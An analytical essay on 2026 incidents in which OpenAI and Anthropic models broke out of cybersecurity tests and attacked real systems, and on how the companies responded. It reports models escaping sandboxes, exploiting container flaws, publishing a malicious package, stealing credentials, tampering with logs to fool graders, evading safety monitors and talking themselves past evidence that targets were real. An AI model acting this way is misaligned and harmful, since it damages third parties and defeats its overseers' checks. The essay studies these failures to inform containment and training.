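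Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one. She may be right about future models, but she is too forgiving of OpenAI's conduct in July, since the company had an alert on June 27, evidence of a takeover on July 5 and the option of disconnecting the service. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, was more careful. He told Booth that companies should strengthen containment and also prepare for a time when even the best practices aren't enough.

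### The access controls OpenAI adopted

OpenAI described its new security measures on August 26 in the technical report and in a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The measures are part of a plan that also covers monitoring, training and incident response.

One measure is to have network equipment block outbound connections to any address that is not on an approved list. This works equally well against an agent looking for test answers, a criminal who has taken over the sandbox and a program with a bug that sends data to the wrong place. It can be bypassed through an approved destination that forwards requests elsewhere, as Artifactory did. OpenAI therefore also prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet indirectly, and allows them only a service that supplies stored copies of online material for specific tasks.

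OpenAI also requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines. A container, the lighter kind of sandbox, shares the core of its operating system with the host computer, so a flaw in that core can let an agent take over the host. A virtual machine has its own core, and The Stack explains that an agent with full control inside it would still have to break through the virtualization software to reach the host, which is much harder though not impossible. On July 19, agents used a recently published flaw to get from a container to its host, which virtual machines should make more difficult. Virtual machines would have made less difference on July 8, because the agents left through a network service and did not need to take over the host.

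Two separate layers now control the network, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. An agent that takes over its sandbox may be able to switch off the inner layer, but the outer one should keep working. The outer layer adds little, however, if both allow traffic to the same vulnerable service. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. On July 19, the agents had created new entry points that could have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to internet traffic.

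OpenAI had removed the shared Artifactory credential from new workloads in early July. When many sandboxes use one credential, responders can't tell from a log which agent did what, and revoking the credential interrupts every sandbox. The shared credential had also given agents a common place to write, and a flaw let them use it to get administrator rights. If each workload has its own credential with narrow permissions, or none, a stolen credential gives an attacker less access, and responders can cancel it without stopping other work. Separate credentials don't prevent agents from using credentials that strangers have left on the open web, as they did against Hugging Face.

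These controls are especially useful because people can apply them without understanding the model. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, uses the Hugging Face incident to argue that security teams should not build controls around predictions of what a model will do, because no list of what it might try is complete. They can instead control the boundary around the model, as long as something outside the model enforces it. This is good advice for a responder who has an hour to act and can't explain the model's behavior. It is less useful to the people deciding whether to use the model again, because the fact that a boundary held today is little evidence of what the model will do when it has more freedom.

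OpenAI acknowledged in July that the controls also slowed its research. In late August, some workloads were still paused pending upgrades.

### When the user has permission

Access controls check permissions and not purposes, so they do little once a legitimate user directs the model toward harm.

The GTG-1002 operators had working accounts, so Claude could attack their targets without crossing any of Anthropic's boundaries. Anthropic could have stopped the campaign by keeping every copy of Claude Code off the internet, but honest security testers and many ordinary programmers would also have lost the tool. OpenAI can keep its research sandboxes off the internet because it decides what the experiments are for, whereas a company that sells an agent lets its customers decide much of what the agent is used for.

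Suppose the wholesaler's employee has a valid login for checking orders on the supplier's server, and the login also gives access to the confidential price list. The employee tells the agent to copy the list. The server is an approved destination, the login belongs to the wholesaler and the agent stays inside its virtual machine, so all of OpenAI's new controls would allow the request. The supplier could still reduce the damage by limiting the login to the wholesaler's own orders. Access controls can limit what a dishonest user can reach through a model, but they can't distinguish good uses of the remaining access from bad ones.

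While investigating the attack, Hugging Face's responders asked commercial AI models to analyze the attackers' logs and code. The providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so the team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. A safeguard against misuse had thus slowed the response to a security failure. To remedy this, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program.

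### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI's announcement of July 21 dealt mainly with security. The company promised stricter controls on infrastructure, said it had reported the vulnerabilities to the software's makers, and offered to help Hugging Face with defense. It also mentioned a need to strengthen the model's alignment. Early coverage also focused on security. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) presented the breach as a sign that capable models can pose serious cybersecurity risks even during tests.

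Many security specialists agreed with that emphasis and blamed OpenAI's engineering. Dan Guido, of the security company Trail of Bits, told TechCrunch in an interview quoted by Lawfare that it was "a containment failure with the safeties turned off." In the view of Jake Williams, of IANS Research, OpenAI's controls had failed on a huge scale. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, considers it more a systems problem than an alignment problem and would like accounts of it to read more like an NTSB crash report.

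Guido's phrase describes two decisions. OpenAI deliberately switched off the safeties, because it couldn't measure how well a model attacks if the model refused to. It then relied on containment for protection that refusals and classifiers help provide in its products. But according to the employee Booth interviewed, agents in evaluations ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. The specialists are clearly right that a company that removes some of its safeguards for a test ought to strengthen the others.

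The attack itself gives them further support. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that researchers who studied Hugging Face's timeline found the attack noisy and its techniques old, the kind any capable human team would use, so a defender might have stopped it. But OpenAI's investigation found that the agents also discovered several previously unknown flaws, both in Artifactory and at Hugging Face, and an old technique can still get past a competent defender when it is applied to an unknown flaw.

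The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, agrees that the incident was an infrastructure failure but does not think this was the most important thing about it. "A stronger box is not the answer," he writes. He expects better models to keep finding ways out until developers repair the training process, which he admits nobody knows how to do. His later post, *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, also blames a total lack of oversight, so he does not blame training alone. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the incident a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend.

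The best evidence for this side is that similar behavior appears on different infrastructure. Mowshowitz cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted to cheat 7.8 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6 percent. Sol was the less important of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. The most common form of cheating by two earlier OpenAI models was attacking a system other than the assigned target. One badly configured package service at OpenAI can't explain those results, though it can explain why cheating on a test turned into a breach of another company.

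Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, takes a position between the two camps in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. He agrees that the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others worried by the incident have reason for concern. But he points out that OpenAI had disabled its guardrails, and he thinks the system was following instructions and trying to cheat on a test, with no motive of its own. Mowshowitz rejects the idea that instructions excuse the model. OpenAI had told it to exploit the software in its tasks, but that did not permit it to attack another company, much as an instruction to make money does not permit robbing a bank.

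Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides ask different questions. Guido and Williams ask what would have kept these models in their sandboxes, and the answer is fairly clear. The sandboxes needed to have no connection to a service that could reach the internet, and someone needed to be watching. Mowshowitz asks what the next, more capable model will do, and repairing today's sandbox can't settle that. A company can test the security remedy by attacking its own sandbox. A change in the model's dispositions is harder to verify, but it would still apply in products where customers need the model to have access to outside systems.

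Mowshowitz also predicted that OpenAI would relax its strict controls once it had patched the flaws, because the company had said the slowdown in research would last while it was patching. In the broader measures of August 26, OpenAI assumes that agents will find unknown flaws and tries to limit how far an agent can get when it does, so on this point its security response was better than he had expected.

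OpenAI also widened its diagnosis. By August 26 it described the models' actions as misaligned and said it had failed to apply important safeguards to the evaluation. Mowshowitz quotes a report by the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models showed what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "various degrees of misalignment." If containment had been the only problem, OpenAI could have rebuilt its sandboxes and trained the same models as before. It used the pause in training to strengthen security, but it also kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence that the models were aligned.

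## What follows when an incident is called misalignment?

Access controls can keep a model out of a system even if no one knows why it tried to get in. Investigators who diagnose misalignment have to explain the attempt, and under Shah and colleagues' definition the explanation has to lie in the model or its training. OpenAI therefore reviewed the training of the models that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic did the same for its Claude models, which had broken into real systems during security tests. Both companies found tasks that had rewarded models for cheating.

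### How a broken task rewards the wrong behavior

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning (RL). The model repeatedly attempts a task in a training environment, which includes a rule for scoring attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score often depends only on the result, so a model can score well in ways the designers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

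OpenAI gives an example from the training runs it reviewed. An agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with an update time of noon on April 22, 2025, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, discovered that its browser ran with administrator rights, used them to take full control of the machine and changed the time. It received a reward, so training reinforced the whole sequence, including the takeover.

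Impossible tasks are especially harmful in RL because the only successes a model can learn from are those that break the rules. Many RL methods compare each attempt with the average score for the same task. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an impossible task, and the 99 honest ones score 0 while one that breaks the rules scores 1. The average is 0.01, so the rule-breaking attempt beats it by 0.99 and every honest attempt falls below it. If the task were possible and half the honest attempts succeeded, the rule-breaking attempt would beat the average by only about 0.5, and so would about 50 honest ones. An agent that correctly reports that an impossible task can't be done scores 0, the same as one that doesn't try.

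The remaining step is that the habit spreads to other tasks. Training on the social media post could teach a model a narrow lesson about changing timestamps, or a much broader one, such as looking for a way around the boundary whenever its tools don't work. A model that learned the broader lesson could apply it in a security test or a customer's network. The main dispute is over how often models learn the broader lesson.

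### What OpenAI found in its training runs

OpenAI searched the reasoning text and outputs from millions of training and evaluation attempts. Cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, although most of it was mild, such as finding an answer on a public website. During one of the runs behind the main model, agents also probed infrastructure outside their task increasingly often. They did this most when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken.

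Agents in training also learned to pass messages through shared infrastructure. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this habit came from training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents was appropriate. If so, a sound training task can also produce a harmful habit when a model applies what it learned in the wrong setting.

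The ExploitGym evaluation then gave the agents many tasks they could not solve. Its 898 tasks included 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents also became more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them reason.

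The agents used their access in ways that fit a habit of pursuing the score. According to Greenblatt, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, partly by tampering with logs. OpenAI found that the models wrote openly about such deceptions in their reasoning and aimed them at automated graders. It found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

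This is good evidence about when the behavior appears, but weaker evidence that the rewards caused it. The models presumably became more capable in the same training runs, and a more capable model may probe more because it detects more openings. The 93 percent figure shows that agents turned to the message board when they were stuck. Someone who blamed the evaluation could respond by deleting the 198 tasks.

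The behavior also depended heavily on instructions. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold, without retraining, when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. But as with the repairs to Artifactory, even a small risk per agent adds up when about 1,200 agents are running.

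To separate the effect of the rewards from everything else that changes during training, a developer has to vary the rewards deliberately.

### Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed environments

Anthropic did something close to this. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes training a model to be misaligned. Researchers collected 80 real training environments, some that models had hacked during training runs and others that reviewers had found could be hacked. The researchers then trained an Opus-class model, from one of Anthropic's larger model families, on all 80.

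They tested the model in simulated scenarios that drew on the Hugging Face attack and on an incident in testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. A second language model made up the result of every command, so the model under test could not damage anything real. It tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems belonging to its developer and other companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building biological weapons if a grader seemed to want it. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring that got in the way of cheating on a task.

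In September, Anthropic published results from a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, with exploits made easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill. Each model got a hacking task that it could not complete honestly, along with a warning that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count. The answer was in a private dataset on a simulated Hugging Face, reachable only through a simulated package manager where other agents had left notes on how to carry out the attack. The model trained to cheat attacked Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, with an error bar from about 26 to 52 percent. Eight production models, which Anthropic had trained for actual use, did not attack it in any run.

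Anthropic also ran its cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before the extra training, and that version misbehaved less. This comparison is the strongest part of the design because it shows that rewarding a model for cheating on ordinary training tasks can lead it to carry out a long attack, which OpenAI's records could only suggest.

The experiment does not show how much cheating in training contributed to any real incident. Anthropic chose the 80 environments because they were hackable, whereas a normal training run mixes flawed tasks with many sound ones. The experiment resembles a toxicology study that uses a very high dose, which can establish that a substance is harmful but not whether people's usual exposure makes them ill. To estimate the effect of a normal mix of tasks, Anthropic would have to vary the share of flawed environments in an otherwise ordinary run.

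A clean result in one scenario is a poor guide to how a model will behave in another. Claude Mythos 5 was one of the eight models that never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, yet it had attacked real systems during an earlier security test. A clean result could also be due to chance. If Anthropic ran each model about 50 times, a model that attacks in 6 percent of runs would still have had roughly a one in 20 chance of never attacking.

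Anthropic believes its work on training environments in spring 2026 is a major reason its production models are unlikely to seek rewards in more dangerous ways. That may be true, but production models differ from the experimental one in other respects, including how much training they had in respecting boundaries, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that work.

Earlier studies disagree on how far cheating spreads to other misbehavior. In 2025, Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat and trained it on some of the company's real coding environments. As soon as the model learned to cheat, it also began cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging research, according to the company's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reproduced part of this result outside Anthropic's production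 training (Golechha, Black and Bloom, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two open-weight models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, learned to cheat on a more varied set of hackable tasks without becoming severely misaligned. The difference might be due to the choice of models or to the tasks, which were probably less realistic than Anthropic's.

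The 2025 work also found that when researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat but did not become misaligned in other ways. This remedy would help against a model that sabotages research, but it would help less in a case like Hugging Face, where the cheating itself did the damage.

### Changes to training before the summer of 2026

A developer that accepts this account of the cause will want to repair or remove the tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic was already doing this long before the summer's incidents, so its main training repairs can't have been responses to them.

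In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a copy saved before the model learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training. A rollback removes a habit more reliably than further training does, but only if someone notices the habit early and the developer has kept a suitable copy.

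By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month and rebuilt the software that runs them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and given a new certification before it could enter another training run.

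Anthropic had also found that some of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting. Developers try to avoid this because a model that gets lower scores for writing down a bad plan may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and carry it out anyway. The rebuilt system included protections against repeating this mistake.

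The other approach is to add tasks that teach the right behavior. For example, developers might make an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, creating what Anthropic calls an alignment environment. The model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. This reverses the incentive in the social media example. The developer of the wholesaler's agent could build a task in which the agent can see a supplier's prices only by using somebody else's password, and reward it for reporting that it doesn't have permission to see them.

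Such training has to include tool use. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic had concluded that the chat-based alignment training it gave its Claude 4 models was enough for conversation but not for agents. When it ran a smaller version of that training on a smaller model, misaligned behavior in agent tasks fell only slightly and soon leveled off.

Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with several early alignment environments and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between runs, and employees found that version much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version without them and now calls that decision a mistake.

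A later experiment supports that judgment. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of its RL training and continued training it with more alignment environments. They measured biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue with its task. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the mid-training copy averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the version with more alignment environments 2.8. Both later versions improved on the mid-training copy, but the one with more alignment environments improved about twice as much. The scores come from simulated scenarios graded by a model, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its exact size.

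### Changes to training after the incidents

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to catch attempts to escape them. It modified the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it. By the end of August most RL had resumed, though some environments were still waiting for manual review.

OpenAI's plan of August 26 covers more of the training process. The company is adding material on unauthorized access and harm to third parties to pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. During RL, separate reward models will identify and discourage unsafe conduct across more kinds of tasks than before. OpenAI is also training agents to resist messages from unverified channels, such as the notes in Artifactory. It had been developing many of these methods well before the incident, so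 the diagnosis mostly led it to apply them more widely and to add remedies for the specific behavior it had found.

Penalties also carry a risk, because an agent can learn to satisfy a reward model, like any other scorer, without doing what its designers wanted. Claude's disclaimers in February are a small example. A penalty that catches most escapes but misses well-hidden ones could produce a model that escapes less often and hides it better. Repairing the task avoids this problem because it leaves less to gain from cheating.

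The plan also commits OpenAI to thresholds for intervening during a training run. Depending on severity, the company would contain the model immediately, correct it during the run or make changes before the next one. The thresholds could address a weakness the incident exposed, which is that agents' probing had risen during training and OpenAI hadn't stopped the run. OpenAI has described the levels of response but not the measurements that would trigger them, so outsiders can't judge how strict the thresholds are.

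### Why repairs to training are slow and uncertain

OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in two days, while Anthropic needed about a month to overhaul its training environments. The overhaul could benefit users only through models trained afterwards, because repairing an environment does not change a model already trained in it. Existing copies of that model will behave the same way until the developer retrains or withdraws them.

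Finding all the flawed tasks is also difficult. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors make it hard, at the scale of its training, to guarantee that every task has a legitimate solution. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some bad environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use for longer. Anthropic suspects that such gaps contributed to its incidents, although it also thinks that its quality checks may have prevented worse ones.

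Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* raises the possibility that some environments reward the appearance of success by their structure, so that perfecting their incentives would leave part of the problem. Many useful tasks, such as writing a persuasive analysis, have no answer that a program can check. A model trained on them may learn to impress the grader even if developers remove every broken coding task.

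Anthropic did not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Milder forms appeared in about 3.4 percent of training episodes early in RL and 2.0 percent late in RL. If training had directly rewarded the habit, the rate should have risen, as probing did in OpenAI's run. One narrower pattern does fit the account of broken tasks. In about 0.025 percent of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which could no longer be solved as intended. The websites in training were in fact simulated, which may have made the model too ready to assume the same elsewhere.

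Anthropic states that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment, even in its own incidents. The effect of the alignment environments suggests that developers can use a remedy without fully understanding the cause. But without that understanding, it is harder to predict whether the remedy will work in a new situation, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe in Mythos 5.

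### Stopping a model instead of retraining it

Because of these limits, a diagnosis of misalignment can justify more drastic steps than retraining. A fault in the model is present wherever the model runs, and the developer may not know for months whether a repair has worked. Other models trained from the same base model may share the fault. Stopping the model takes effect at once and doesn't depend on understanding the cause.

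By July 23, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work that used the family of internal research models behind the attack and locked up their weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. It then moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. On July 29, it found and shut down another version that was still receiving a little traffic, which shows that even a developer may not know everywhere its model is running.

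These measures go well beyond what a security failure would require. But OpenAI did not decide which models to stop based on the diagnosis alone. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and OpenAI kept offering it to customers. OpenAI reasoned that the commercial version runs with safeguards that the test had removed, and the large effect of its product prompts partly supports that argument. Withdrawing Sol would also have cost far more than shelving a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

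A pause in training is harder to attribute to one diagnosis. That summer, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this followed both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework. A company could pause for the second reason even if its models were perfectly aligned, because a criminal might steal or misuse them. The longer hold on OpenAI's largest planned run, pending evidence of alignment, depends more clearly on the misalignment diagnosis. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* noted that it was unclear whether the remedies would be enough, particularly while OpenAI was making its models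 more capable.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time for work on security and alignment. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. A developer can therefore take one of the largest steps available without first diagnosing a specific problem, if it thinks the general risk is high enough.

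Outsiders can do little to check such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It adds that the company's October filing for its stock market listing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, which the filing attributed to protecting the model's weights from theft. If that is right, the delay began as a security measure, and Anthropic later presented it as an alignment measure too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had raised a similar concern about the companies' temporary slowdowns during the summer. He told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", and that companies should use the extra time to add the serious preventative controls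 he thought were still missing.

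## Did the safeguards change when Anthropic changed its diagnosis?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published three accounts of the same break-ins within six weeks, and its diagnosis changed. On July 30 it mainly blamed the setup of its tests. On August 31 it blamed both the setup and the models, and on September 9 it focused on the models. Because the events stayed the same, these accounts come close to isolating the effect of the diagnosis. Comparing the remedies for the espionage campaign and the Hugging Face attack can't do that, because the two incidents differ in so many other ways. If safeguards follow from diagnoses, Anthropic's list of safeguards should have changed too.

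### The four break-ins

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar behavior. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude had broken into a real organization's systems. The search had missed some runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work, and says it found no other case as severe.

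All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organization's machine and retrieve hidden information, the flag. The outside testing company Irregular built the exercises, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Claude could reach the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the configuration. Anthropic also did not specify in the prompts which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in Anthropic's products.

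Anthropic studied three of the models in depth, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, then came across a real company with almost the same name. In four runs it recognized that the company's system was real and carried on. It mostly assumed the company was part of the exercise because the test network could reach it. It copied passwords and user data, and in one run it deleted a user's account.

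Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install code. Early in the run it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's leaked credentials to get into its database.

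The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target shut down partway through the exercise, so the model looked for another and spent some time testing whether the internet was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica of it, and broke into a company's systems. When it later recognized that the company was real, it declared the target out of scope and stopped.

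Anthropic has examined the January case less closely. In that case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from ending the task. It then broke into a stranger's machine that it took to be part of the exercise.

### Three diagnoses in six weeks

On July 30 Anthropic judged the three incidents it then knew of "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic argued that the models had been given false information and had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they reached were simulated. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the break-ins were mostly mistakes made possible by a security failure. Anthropic acknowledged that the distinction was not perfectly clear. It was also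 somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped.

On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that Mythos 5 had also attacked real people during one of its tests. Anthropic still emphasized testing. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely.

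By August 31, Anthropic believed that the incidents it had reported in July reflected a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence that they were on the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic called these findings preliminary and had not yet established whether the models had knowingly disregarded the evidence.

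On September 9 Anthropic confirmed both alignment problems, now calling the first "biased reasoning". It also withdrew part of its July account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It had since used other methods, including rerunning the models with edited evidence. It found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its task or tried to evade oversight.

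In its later accounts, Anthropic kept the operational diagnosis and added a second cause. It still called the configuration error the proximate cause and believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

The larger reversal was in which model looked worst. In July, it was Opus 4.7, the only model that had kept attacking after recognizing that a system was real. Mythos 5 was partly excused because it had believed it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic no longer accepted that excuse at face value, so it was most concerned about Mythos 5. Anthropic also suspected that the research model had stopped partly by luck. These revisions affect the choice of remedy. Opus 4.7 usually backed off when Anthropic made it clear that an attack was unauthorized, so better instructions might have prevented much of the damage. Instructions are less dependable with a model that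 explains away inconvenient evidence, which strengthens the case for changing its training.

### The safeguards at each date

The table lists the measures that Anthropic announced with each diagnosis, next to related work that it had begun earlier.

| Safeguard | Before the incidents came to light | July 30: mainly operational | August 31: operational and alignment | September 9: focus on alignment |
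|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Sandboxes kept apart from production systems; company-wide security drive from April | Promise to secure the whole testing process | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal cyber tests; more attempts to break the sandboxes | No major addition |
| Monitoring | Live monitoring of some high-risk tests; later review of a sample of transcripts | Promise of wider continuous monitoring and better investigation tools | Classifier that blocks escape attempts and ends the run; wider review of internal agent use | Extra classifier for reviewing internal use; plan to make monitors harder to mislead |
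| Partner rules | No common set described | Promise of stricter checks on vendors | Common practices for partners testing pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards | No major addition |
| Prompt wording | False statement that there was no internet access; no limits on targets | Admission that a clear scope would probably have helped | Explicit scope, phrased as instructions | No major addition |
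| Training | February rollback; April freeze; early alignment environments | Promise of more training on the conduct seen in Mythos 5 | Pause in higher-risk reinforcement learning; classifier for escape attempts there | Continued expansion of alignment training, including deliberately impossible tasks |
| Pre-release tests | Alignment audits that did not anticipate these conditions | No specific new test | Research simulations based partly on the summer's incidents | Three new scenarios as a standard part of testing |

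Anthropic's most drastic early step, stopping all its cyber evaluations, is missing from the table because it came before any of the diagnoses. Anthropic stopped them on July 23, as soon as it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents the next day and published its first diagnosis a week later. Anthropic could stop the tests without knowing why the models had behaved as they did, just as OpenAI could cut off its research environment.

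In the security drive that began in April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations during the drive, especially those run in other companies' environments. It had much of the necessary expertise before July but had not applied it where the incidents happened.

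Anthropic followed up on its July promise of stricter checks on vendors with partner rules dated August 31. Under these rules, cyber tests should have no internet access by default, and partners should verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision. They should also confirm that each challenge has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task tend to look outside it. During the exercise, they should run a live monitor that has been given its limits.

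The rule on prompt wording replaces a claim, "You do not have internet access", with an instruction, "You should not access the internet". The difference matters when the configuration is wrong. Suppose the wholesaler tells its agent that the supplier's server is unreachable, and the agent reaches it anyway. The agent now knows it was told something false, and it might guess that the server is a copy. An instruction to stay off the server would still apply, whether the server was real or not.

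### How much did the new diagnosis add?

Most of the August measures carried out what Anthropic had promised in July. The blocking classifier, the stronger isolation and the partner rules would all have made sense if the models had only been misinformed. Anthropic had also promised more training in July, because it thought Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed. So the first diagnosis did not rule out a fault in the model or training to correct it.

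A smaller group of measures fits the later diagnosis better. The clearest example is the plan to make monitors harder to mislead. It followed from the finding that Mythos 5's claims about a simulation could lead a monitor to conclude that no real harm was happening. A company that believed those claims were sincere and reasonable would have had less reason to worry about a monitor accepting them.

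The new pre-release tests may well have also resulted from the changed diagnosis. One gives the model a misconfigured capture-the-flag task that can be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and checks whether the model does so. A company that blamed only the configuration would be more likely to test the configuration. But Anthropic had said in July that it needed more testing to learn whether newer models behaved better, so it might have built something similar without changing its diagnosis.

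Changes to training are harder to attribute to the new diagnosis, because Anthropic was already repairing its training environments and had built its first alignment environments before the incidents came to light. After the September investigation, Anthropic had a stronger reason to expand the alignment environments and regretted leaving them out of Mythos 5's training. For training, the new diagnosis seems to have made Anthropic give more weight to a remedy it already had.

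Time alone could explain much of the growth in the list. Anthropic published its first account one week after it began its review, which was enough time to promise a monitoring system but hardly to build and test one. Any company that kept working on the problem would probably have had more to announce after six weeks, even without revising its diagnosis.

Public pressure also increased. Anthropic noted growing discussion of whether AI companies should slow down. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, placed the September disclosure amid wider scrutiny of AI agents that had broken out onto the internet. The week before, Reuters had revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI had not disclosed. This pressure could have led Anthropic both to give a more self-critical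 diagnosis and to list more safeguards, without either change causing the other.

On the public evidence, the change in diagnosis probably accounts for the work on misleading reasoning, some of the new tests and a greater emphasis on alignment training, but for little of the new isolation or the partner rules. This is hard to confirm because no one can observe what Anthropic would have done if it had kept its July diagnosis. OpenAI is a poor comparison because it also widened its diagnosis during August. Anthropic did not drop any of its July promises when it decided that the models were partly to blame.

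### The UK institute's incident as a partial control

AISI's incident helps with one part of this problem because AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so that agents could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. If Claude broke into real systems during Anthropic's tests mainly because it was falsely told it was offline, it should have behaved better in a test designed to be online.

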